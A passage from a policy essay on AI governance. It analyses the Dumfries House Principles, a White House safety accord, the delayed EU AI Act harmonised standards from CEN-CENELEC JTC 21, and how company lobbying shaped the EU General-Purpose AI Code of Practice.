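The Dumfries House Principles were even less demanding of the companies present. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and in December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles at a reception in Buckingham Palace. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV lists some of them: AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", humans must always control it, and it must serve humanity and the environment.

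Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, according to The National, which adds that the principles aren't designed to shape future regulation. Neither report mentions a company signing anything. A company can associate itself with the text by sending someone to a reception, without accepting any particular sentence in it, which removes nearly all of the difficulty of agreeing and most of the value of agreement. One principle, that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", would matter if it became law, because it concerns liability. Lawyers for a developer and for its customers would probably disagree at once about what share is proportionate, and the principle doesn't define it.

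### Least ambitious outcome or first step

The accord looks like a clear case of Underdal's law, under which a group that needs everyone's agreement goes no further than its least enthusiastic party. AI Central makes this argument in other words, claiming that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, and that the companies had spent September publicly demanding far more than they agreed to. Amodei had asked for slower development and for outside evaluators working inside the companies, but the accord includes neither.

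The accord seems to require a modest amount of new work from at least some of the six companies, so the claim that they already did everything in it is probably too strong. If all six had already had an internal team and an external auditor of the kind described, they would hardly have needed three months to form the team and hire the auditor. A company might have used outside testers for particular models without ever having its controls audited as a whole.

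The least enthusiastic party may not have been a company. Trump also had to sign, and on the day of the signing he said the country should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. Even if all six companies had wanted a limit on training, they could not have put it in a White House accord without his agreement. The text may therefore reflect what the President would accept more than how far the companies disagree. The Paris call, in which he had no part, gives this some support.

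Those who see such pledges as first steps can point to a law that California passed in September 2025, sixteen months after Seoul. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to a million dollars for each violation. The law made one of the main Seoul promises a legal duty in the state where many of the signatories are based. The companies' existing frameworks made it easier to pass, because legislators could require something the companies already claimed to do.

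However, the law still leaves the most contentious decision, where to set the thresholds, to each developer, as the Seoul pledge did. The developer must describe how it sets them. The law added a penalty to the pledge but kept its lenient content, and a company that fears penalties has a reason to write a framework that it can't easily break.

The White House's earlier pledge is less encouraging. Seven companies signed voluntary commitments in July 2023, and eight more followed that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). They promised, among other things, to test their systems internally and externally before release. The commitments were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments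 from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explains, so the drafters plainly saw them as a first step. Three years later, no such federal regulation exists, and the plan for a federally supervised industry regulator has stalled. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which had all made the 2023 commitments, returned to the White House to promise outside scrutiny again.

Anthropic's revision shows that companies can also weaken their pledges. A company that makes a strict promise alone comes under pressure to withdraw it if its rivals do not follow. An initial pledge is therefore more likely to last if something binds the company to it, such as a law, a contract or a customer's requirement, but the accord has none of these yet.

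On balance, each description is right about a different stage. The texts start out close to what the least willing necessary signatory would have accepted anyway, and how they develop after that depends mostly on people who did not sign them. The December dates are a partial exception, since the companies agreed to them with the task force and without any new law. But they are dates for hiring people and holding meetings, which all six could easily accept.

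The minimum standards due on 31 January 2027 are a better test. If each company writes its own, they will range from lenient to strict, as the Seoul frameworks do. If the six companies write them together, they will have to bargain over a common text, probably for the first time on this subject with both Meta and xAI taking part. They have less than two months, whereas the six members of the Frontier Model Forum needed about a year to agree on how to share information. It would not be surprising if they produced a common standard with few requirements, or six separate ones.

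The standards the signatories write may also affect companies that have no part in writing them. AI Central suspects that the signatories want Congress to codify a structure they already have, so that smaller and open-weight developers would have to pay to copy it. An auditor and an independent board committee are a small expense for Google and a considerable one for a start-up with forty employees. The accord is addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models, which most start-ups don't do. But if a future law adopted the standards and defined "frontier" broadly, it would bind developers that had no say in them, and those developers would bear the external costs of an agreement among their largest competitors.

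## European standards committees and the delayed AI Act standards

The companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 January 2027 to write minimum standards for their own controls. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave two standards bodies almost two years to write standards for the AI Act. They missed the deadline by more than a year, and the first standard gained legal effect only in October 2026. These bodies follow a formal consensus procedure with national delegations, public comments and votes. The EU cited their slow progress as one reason for postponing some of the Act's main duties.

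### What a harmonised standard does

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, assesses creditworthiness or helps run critical infrastructure. A company that offers such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Since 1985, EU product laws have often set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies, and the AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and a code of practice.

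A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

A maker of recruitment software can ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way. But it then has to work out which bias tests would satisfy a regulator, and it may learn that it guessed wrong only when the regulator opens a case. Makers of some biometric systems have a further reason to want standards, because the Act generally lets them assess their own products only if they have applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they need an outside certifier. Companies therefore have a legal reason to follow these standards, but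 not the Frontier Model Forum's briefs.

### From request to Official Journal

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany.

Only national bodies vote in JTC 21, so a company that wants to influence a standard sends employees to a national committee that follows JTC 21's work. The national committee agrees on the country's comments, decides how the country will vote and nominates experts to JTC 21's working groups, which write the drafts. An engineer from a German company can help write a draft in a working group and then help decide Germany's vote on it. Four European organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups, also follow the work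 but cannot vote.

| Stage | Who decides | How a standard can stall or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission issues it, and CEN and CENELEC accept or refuse | They refuse the task |
| New work item | National members of JTC 21 | Members disagree about what the standard should cover |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group, by consensus | Sustained objections keep the draft in the group |
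| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote | The draft gets too few votes |
| Comment resolution | The working group | Experts cannot agree on the changes |
| Formal vote | National bodies, which vote yes or no | The final text gets too few votes |
| Assessment | The Commission | It declines to cite the standard |
| Objection after citation | A member state or the European Parliament objects, and the Commission decides | The Commission restricts or withdraws the citation |

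Under the internal regulations CEN and CENELEC have had in recent years, a standard needs a double majority in the formal vote. At least 55 per cent of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries voting in favour must have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries that voted. Abstentions don't count. If 30 members vote, 17 must be in favour, so 14 can block a standard. A few of the most populous countries can also block it together, but no country can do so alone.

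The European Commission has no vote, but it is a veto player in Tsebelis's sense because a standard gives a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cites it. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. It said these officials explain the law to the experts and point out early which passages would prevent citation, but leave the drafting to the experts.

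### The October 2025 measures

The Commission's original deadline for the standards was 30 April 2025. In 2024 its Joint Research Centre (JRC) reported that work had gone more slowly than expected. It said committee members had struggled to agree on which new standards to start and what each should cover, which tested "the limits of decision-making processes". In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. The Commission issued a revised request later that year.

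In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, with the aim of having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
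- If a draft passed the public enquiry, it would skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

The first change weakened the working groups' ability to hold up a draft until they agreed, and the second removed a veto point. Suppose a national body supports a draft except for one clause on human oversight. Normally it can ask for a change during the enquiry and still reject the final text if the change isn't made. Under the October measures, it has to either vote against the whole draft at the enquiry or accept the clause and hope for a better one in the next version.

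According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. In response to such concerns, CEN and CENELEC pointed out that the enquiry remained open to everyone. That is true, but commenters have less influence if the committee can publish the standard before acting on their comments. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the boards lowered decision-making costs and raised the external costs for members who disliked a draft.

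### One standard in force

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the procedure. It went out for enquiry in October 2025. In Germany, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a comment period from 20 February to 20 April 2026 and a price of at least 149.80 euros for the draft. Members did hold a formal vote on this standard, which closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The standard was published in July, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. Its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to the database Digital Policy Alert.

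Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The company still has to show by other means that its product is accurate or that its data are suitable. No other AI Act standard appears to have been cited by early December 2026, and the main ones outstanding cover harder subjects.

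| Subject and article of the Act | Draft | A question the experts have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (9) | prEN 18228 | When is the risk that remains after safeguards acceptable? |
| Data and bias (10) | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | When does a dataset represent people well enough? |
| Logging (12) | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Which events must a system record? |
| Transparency and human oversight (13 and 14) | prEN 18229-1 | What must a supervisor be able to see and stop? |
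| Accuracy and robustness (15) | prEN 18229-2 | Which tests count, and how should companies run them? |
| Cybersecurity (15) | prEN 18282 | Which attacks must a system withstand? |
| Conformity assessment (43) | prEN 18285 | How should an assessor check all this? |

Some of these standards were not far behind at first. When EN 18286 reached its enquiry, Adam Leon Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft standard on logging already had consensus and would go to a ballot within weeks.

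### How the delay moved the law

The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Even if the October 2025 measures had worked perfectly, the standards would have arrived at least two months after that date, so companies would have had to comply before they knew what the standards required.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

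The amending regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists the "delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons why complying had become more burdensome than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing products. The missing standards were probably only part of the political reason for the amendment. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act, and some of them would have wanted a delay even if the standards had been ready. But the missing standards gave them a practical argument that supporters of the Act found hard to answer.

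Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect a further extension if the standards are late again.

Fixed dates affect bargaining inside JTC 21. If the duties had to wait for the standards, as originally proposed, a company that disliked the duties would gain from every month of delay in the committee. With fixed dates, delay leaves the company with a legal duty and no safe way to show that it complies, which puts more pressure on holdouts. But legislators have already moved the dates once, so companies may reasonably suspect that they would do it again.

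The Commission could also put pressure on the committee by writing its own rules, known as common specifications, which the Act allows when standards are missing or inadequate. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do this but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory, and that it might issue guidance in the meantime. Because the Commission is reluctant to write its own rules, the possibility gives the experts little reason to hurry.

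### ISO/IEC 42001, which an international committee did agree on

While JTC 21 was drafting, a larger and more varied committee finished a standard on a related subject. This was the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. ISO and IEC published the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It covers managing AI within an organisation.

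ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check how well its measures work and keep improving them. Auditors can certify that the organisation does so. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or prohibit any model capabilities. If one bank rejects any credit model that wrongly turns down more than 2 per cent of good applicants, and another accepts 10 per cent, both can be certified as long as they follow their own procedures. Countries with very different laws and values could therefore agree on the standard, much as very different chemical firms could accept the Responsible Care codes.

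JTC 21 might have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. The Commission considered this and rejected it, partly because the standard and the Act define risk differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If recruitment software unfairly rejects older applicants, a company thinking about its own objectives might worry mainly about lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and accept the risk if both seemed unlikely. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them finds out. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to consider effects on individuals, but the Commission still thought the difference too large for the standard to satisfy the law.

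The existing ISO standards also had gaps. Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the Act, including its assessment procedures, and BSI (2026), the British standards body, found nothing corresponding to this in ISO/IEC 42001 or in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. EN 18286 therefore follows the structure of Article 17, but it too mainly covers how a company organises its work. European experts, like those on the international committee, finished a management standard before they settled how well a system has to perform.

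### Why the standards were late

The deadline was optimistic from the start. According to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, ISO plans its standards for 18, 24 or 36 months, and the Commission allowed 23 months for a whole set. EN 18286 took 37 months from the request to the end of the formal vote. That is about as long as an ordinary ISO standard on the slowest track, and it is notable only because a law depended on the standard. There are several other explanations for the rest of the delay, with varying support.

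Of the possible causes of the delay, disagreement among members has the most direct evidence. The JRC attributes the delay to the difficulty of reaching consensus on work items and their scope, so the disagreement began before members argued over technical details. Some of the later arguments were about values. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that the drafters had to make discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights.

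Roberts and Ziosi give an example of such a choice from their interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. Under the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If half of the male applicants get an interview, at least 40 per cent of the women should too. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Testing cannot resolve a conflict between two countries' equality laws. An ISO/IEC report on bias avoids the problem by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy and not directly addressing fairness. This makes agreement easier but leaves out what people disagree about.

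The task was also new. European standards bodies have long experience with matters such as the strength of a lift cable, but very little with discrimination. Researchers have good methods for measuring bias in systems that sort people into categories, but agree far less on how to measure it in language models that write text. The effects of novelty and disagreement on the delay are hard to separate, because either could explain the order in which the drafts advanced. Quality management had decades of precedent and little to dispute, so it should have finished first under either explanation.

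A shortage of experts probably contributed to the delay, but adding people would not have solved it. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Others said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because those who could not attend regularly were replaced by newcomers, who reopened questions the group had nearly settled. CEN and CENELEC seem to have drawn the same conclusion in October 2025, when they limited the drafting group to experts who were already active.

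The late completion of the AI Act was a bigger obstacle to the standards than the Commission's late guidance. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and legislators adopted the final text of the Act in June 2024, so the experts spent more than half of their original 23 months working from a law that could still change. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). They determine who has to meet the requirements, but experts can write a test for accuracy without knowing exactly which companies will need it.

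The Commission's demands also lengthened the work. If it had accepted ISO/IEC 42001, JTC 21 could have had a standard for Article 17 in 2024. After the Commission's review in February 2025, the experts returned to drafts that they might otherwise have submitted. Part of the delay therefore came from seeking a stricter result, since a committee that did not have to satisfy a demanding reviewer with a veto could have settled for whatever its members already accepted.

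Nobody seems to have compared JTC 21's contested drafts with similar uncontested ones, as Simcoe did for the IETF, so it is impossible to tell how many months each cause added. The unfinished law and the disputes over scope best explain the slow start, while the Commission's objections and the difficulty of the subject probably caused much of the later delay. A shortage of experienced people made each problem worse.

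### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire JTC 21's own task group had launched in March 2025.

The two claims are compatible, because the questionnaire counted people and did not measure their influence. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five. At those rates, ten company experts would put in 800 hours a week and sixty civil society experts would put in 300. The interviewee was describing extremes in AI standards work generally, so these figures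 are not estimates for JTC 21. But they show how a majority of the experts can still have much less time in total to read drafts and write proposals.

Some interviewees said that large companies with offices in many countries also place experts on several national committees, and so influence more than one vote. This works in ISO and IEC, where each country has one vote. The tactic could work in JTC 21 too, where it would be most useful in populous countries.

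Other evidence makes complete domination unlikely. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, the consumers' organisation, has experts in every working group. The EU pays for much of this participation. Its grants for standards work on all subjects, including AI, average about 1.37 million euros a year for ANEC and 366,000 for the trade unions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, nevertheless argue that industry's role in writing standards and the discretion the Act leaves to providers could together weaken the limits on AI agents.

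Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the committee's online platform records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. CEN and CENELEC also keep minutes and working documents confidential. The Commission defended this confidentiality, arguing that a draft is not yet law and that disclosure would harm the two bodies commercially. It also rejected applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to act on the matter, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

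Publishing affiliations would take little effort and would let others check the claim of dominance. Publishing minutes is a harder choice because it could slow agreement, since experts may concede a point more easily when their employers and rivals cannot read about it. But it would also let researchers study delays in JTC 21 as Simcoe did at the IETF.

### A division of labour with faster bodies

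Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI and several other frontier AI companies as largely absent from formal standards work. These companies had no tradition of taking part, and their products could function without the standards. They preferred quicker bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose briefs and reports often serve a similar purpose. A formal committee can therefore spend three years on a text with little input from the companies that understand the newest models best.

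Roberts and Ziosi considered three remedies. One was for newer bodies to replace the formal ones, as the IETF largely did for the internet, but without outside pressure, companies have less reason to write strict safety standards than compatibility standards. Another was for formal bodies to use their fast-track procedures more often. Roberts and Ziosi thought that these would still be too slow, and that they would weaken scrutiny and make it easier for companies to control the result. Committee members raised much the same concern about the October 2025 measures.

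They preferred to divide the work. Formal bodies would standardise "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is fairly settled, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Specialist institutions would write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, which need frequent revision. For example, a European standard might require a company to test its language model for bias before release, and refer to current tests from MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes benchmarks, or from a government AI safety institute. When models changed, the specialists could update the tests without reopening the standard.

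MLCommons and the Partnership on AI already have formal links with the ISO/IEC committee, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the committee's ties to government safety institutes were weak. They hoped that closer cooperation would also reduce forum shopping, in which a company picks the body whose rules suit it best. Cooperation would do this only if the standard specified which tests counted. If a company could choose between demanding tests and easy ones, the arrangement would make forum shopping easier.

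The proposal also moves some of the hardest decisions to groups with fewer participants. Whoever selects the test questions and the passing score decides how much bias or danger is acceptable, even if the document looks purely technical. A consortium can decide faster than JTC 21 partly because it doesn't have to satisfy trade unions, consumer groups and dozens of national bodies. As a compromise, the formal committee could set the passing score and let specialists design the tests. The committee would then have to agree on a number, which was not necessary for ISO/IEC 42001.

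## The EU code of practice: independent drafters and companies free to refuse

Thirteen experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in just over nine months, while JTC 21 was still arguing over standards for high-risk systems. The code appeared on 10 July 2025. Developers could comment on the drafts and meet the drafters privately, but they had no vote on the text. Each could refuse to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three chapters, xAI signed one, and Meta signed none.

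### A duty that would apply anyway

Legislators added general-purpose models to the AI Act late in the negotiations, and the rules lacked detail. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that formal standards bodies could not have supplied the detail in time, so the Act provided for a code of practice. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate these models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

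A company that follows the code can point to it as evidence that it meets these duties. The evidence isn't conclusive, according to the preamble of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Act reserves the formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The code is a stopgap until those standards exist, which is expected in August 2027 or later, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

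The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2025 with or without a code. If the drafters had not finished by then, or if the Commission's AI Office had found their text inadequate, the Commission could have issued common rules itself, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. In the testing example at the start, blocking agreement preserved the status quo of no testing, but a developer that somehow blocked the code would still have had a legal duty, either with no guidance on how to meet it or with rules that the Commission had written alone. Stalling therefore made sense only for a company that hoped to delay the Act itself.

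### Thirteen people hold the pen

The AI Office appointed the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interest in the outcome. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Marta Ziosi, Roberts's co-author on the study of AI standards committees. The thirteen led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, covering its assessment, technical reduction and governance.

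Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September 2024. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the chairs then decided what to change. The first draft came out on 14 November and attracted 354 written responses. When the second came out on 19 December, its drafters admitted that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet worked on them. The chairs could publish a draft and continue with objections unanswered, whereas an IETF chair could not have declared rough consensus in that position. The third draft was about a month late, and the final text missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks.

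The AI Office gave the chairs legal advice throughout the drafting. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both had to judge the code adequate, so either could veto it.

The AI Office invited developers to their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round because the code was mainly addressed to them, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The AI Office promised to send everyone else summary minutes, but sources cited in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, said the minutes never arrived.

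According to the same investigation, the other 350 or so organisations submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings the organisations could not unmute themselves or post comments, only react with emojis. They got their own workshop after the third draft. A staff member of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process.

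Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers, but a company that can question a drafter for an afternoon has more influence than one of a thousand people on a muted call. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

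Access seems to have narrowed further towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had private meetings and were the only ones to see the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, so he had reason to know how it works, though he and Oueslati openly argue for a stricter code. Euronews (2025) reported that campaign groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that supported the drafting. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the consultants summarised written comments for the drafters, which is a modest job but should not go to a company with a client in the dispute.

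### Outside evaluation

The first draft required signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, for instance by the AI Office or other outsiders. The Decoder noted that the Act contains no such requirement. The Act's preamble mentions internal or external testing and leaves the choice to the provider.

The companies took advantage of this. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that outside assessment should be optional because qualified assessors were scarce and nobody had yet established how to tell a valid external test from a poor one. It proposed that the code only encourage outside assessment, and only when a model posed additional risks compared with existing models and the provider lacked the expertise to assess those risks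 but could find a qualified assessor.

The final code nevertheless kept the duty to get outside evaluation. A company can skip it if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions resemble two of the industry paper's conditions. The code omits the third, which concerned a company's own expertise. That exception would have mattered most, because every large developer believes it has enough expertise.

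### The list of risks

The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which a provider had to assess, and a weaker category of additional risks for consideration. Companies could now ask for a specific risk to be put in the weaker category, and Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical words, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged there. The third draft placed it there. Under that draft, a provider had to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

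Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in protest. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the change, since the Trump administration was hostile to European technology rules. The American government later wrote to the Commission to criticise the code.

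The companies did not get everything they wanted here either. The industry paper asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that providers must assess, arguing that manipulation depends on how a company builds a model into a product. The drafters kept it. The final code requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Providers must also look for other risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

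This list goes beyond what most of the companies had chosen for themselves. OpenAI had recently dropped persuasion from its list, and xAI's did not include manipulation. Both signed the safety chapter anyway. If the companies had needed to agree unanimously on a list, it would probably not include manipulation.

### Copyright

Business Europe, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright, and several already faced lawsuits over it. A source at a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted external evaluation, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules.

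Early drafts required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof, because a developer would have to show that it had respected copyright before anyone accused it of infringement. The third draft instead required developers to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

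Authors had the opposite complaint, that they were the ones who had to supply proof. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council said that companies had used writers' work without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". She had also asked for a list of participants to look for allies, but did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen.

The final text has 40 measures, five of them on copyright, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). None of the five deals specifically with datasets a developer gets from somebody else. The final wording on infringing output is a little firmer than the third draft's and requires appropriate technical safeguards. Developers must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated visitors what they may collect. Robots.txt was not designed to distinguish between kinds of AI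 use, the gap the IETF's AI Preferences group was trying to fill.

### Influence without a vote

The changes between drafts match the companies' requests closely enough to suggest that lobbying worked, but it is hard to say how much it contributed because the companies also had a good legal argument. A code of practice can explain the duties in the Act but not add to them, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the final text states that it does not. Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce had objected that even the first draft went beyond the Act. The drafters' own legal advisers may have told them the same.

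Legal limits cannot explain the whole pattern. The Act explicitly allows internal testing, so the argument about overreach was at least as strong against compulsory outside evaluation as against copyright due diligence. Yet the drafters kept outside evaluation and dropped due diligence. They gave way most where the companies objected most strongly, as one would expect if the drafters were worried about losing signatures.

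The Commission wanted to show that the Act was compatible with innovation, and a code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed it. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters would give them enough to make them sign. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, the code's success had come to be measured by its signatures, which let companies dilute it by threatening not to sign.

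A company has the most influence of this kind when the drafters are unsure whether it will sign, because they gain nothing by accommodating a company that is certain to sign or certain to refuse. Google, which cast doubt on its participation before joining, was in a better bargaining position than Meta. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory instead says Meta refused to sign unless the code changed significantly, which would have given Meta more bargaining power.

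The code also leaves many decisions to the companies. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it often lets companies choose the measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", provided they justify the choice. Each company sets its own risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. Companies that tolerate different levels of risk can therefore all sign, as they could in Seoul. But under the code, each has to send its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which can disagree with the company's reasoning.

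### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories in Euronews on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, plus xAI for the safety chapter. Gardhouse and colleagues had counted 24 a little earlier. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but the Commission warns that its list can be out of date, so the lower number does not prove that anyone left. All the large companies Kroet named in 2025 are still on the list.

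The signatories include five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, together with IBM, Cohere, and the European developers Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, but no Chinese developer. The Forum's sixth member, Meta, refused to sign. In a lobbying paper on the second draft, Meta had called the text "regulatory overreach" that threatened AI innovation in the EU. When it confirmed its refusal in July 2025, it argued that the final code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement from a technology trade association, also called the burden on providers disproportionate, so Meta's opinion of the text was not unusual, but most of the companies that shared it signed the code.

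xAI took a middle course. It supported the safety chapter and rejected the rest, describing the copyright rules in particular as an overreach. xAI had been late with its own safety framework and did not belong to the Forum, so its signature on the most demanding chapter was a real gain for the Commission.

The drafters made this possible by writing three separate chapters. An example with invented figures shows what a body gains and loses this way. Suppose two companies rate each chapter by how much better or worse off they would be signing it than proving their compliance another way.

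| | Safety | Transparency | Copyright | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Company B | 4 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

If companies must sign the whole code or none of it, B signs and A stays out. If they can choose chapters, A signs only the safety chapter and B signs all but the copyright chapter. They sign three chapters in total either way, but with a free choice both are covered on safety and neither on copyright. Splitting a text brings in a company that objects strongly to one part of it. But companies with milder objections no longer have to accept that part to get the others, so the body loses the trades it could make by linking issues.

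Only xAI opted out of part of the code, although Google and Microsoft had also fought the copyright rules. The third draft's concessions may have satisfied Google and Microsoft. They may also have thought that opting out of the copyright chapter would invite questions during ongoing copyright lawsuits.

### What a company that refuses must still do

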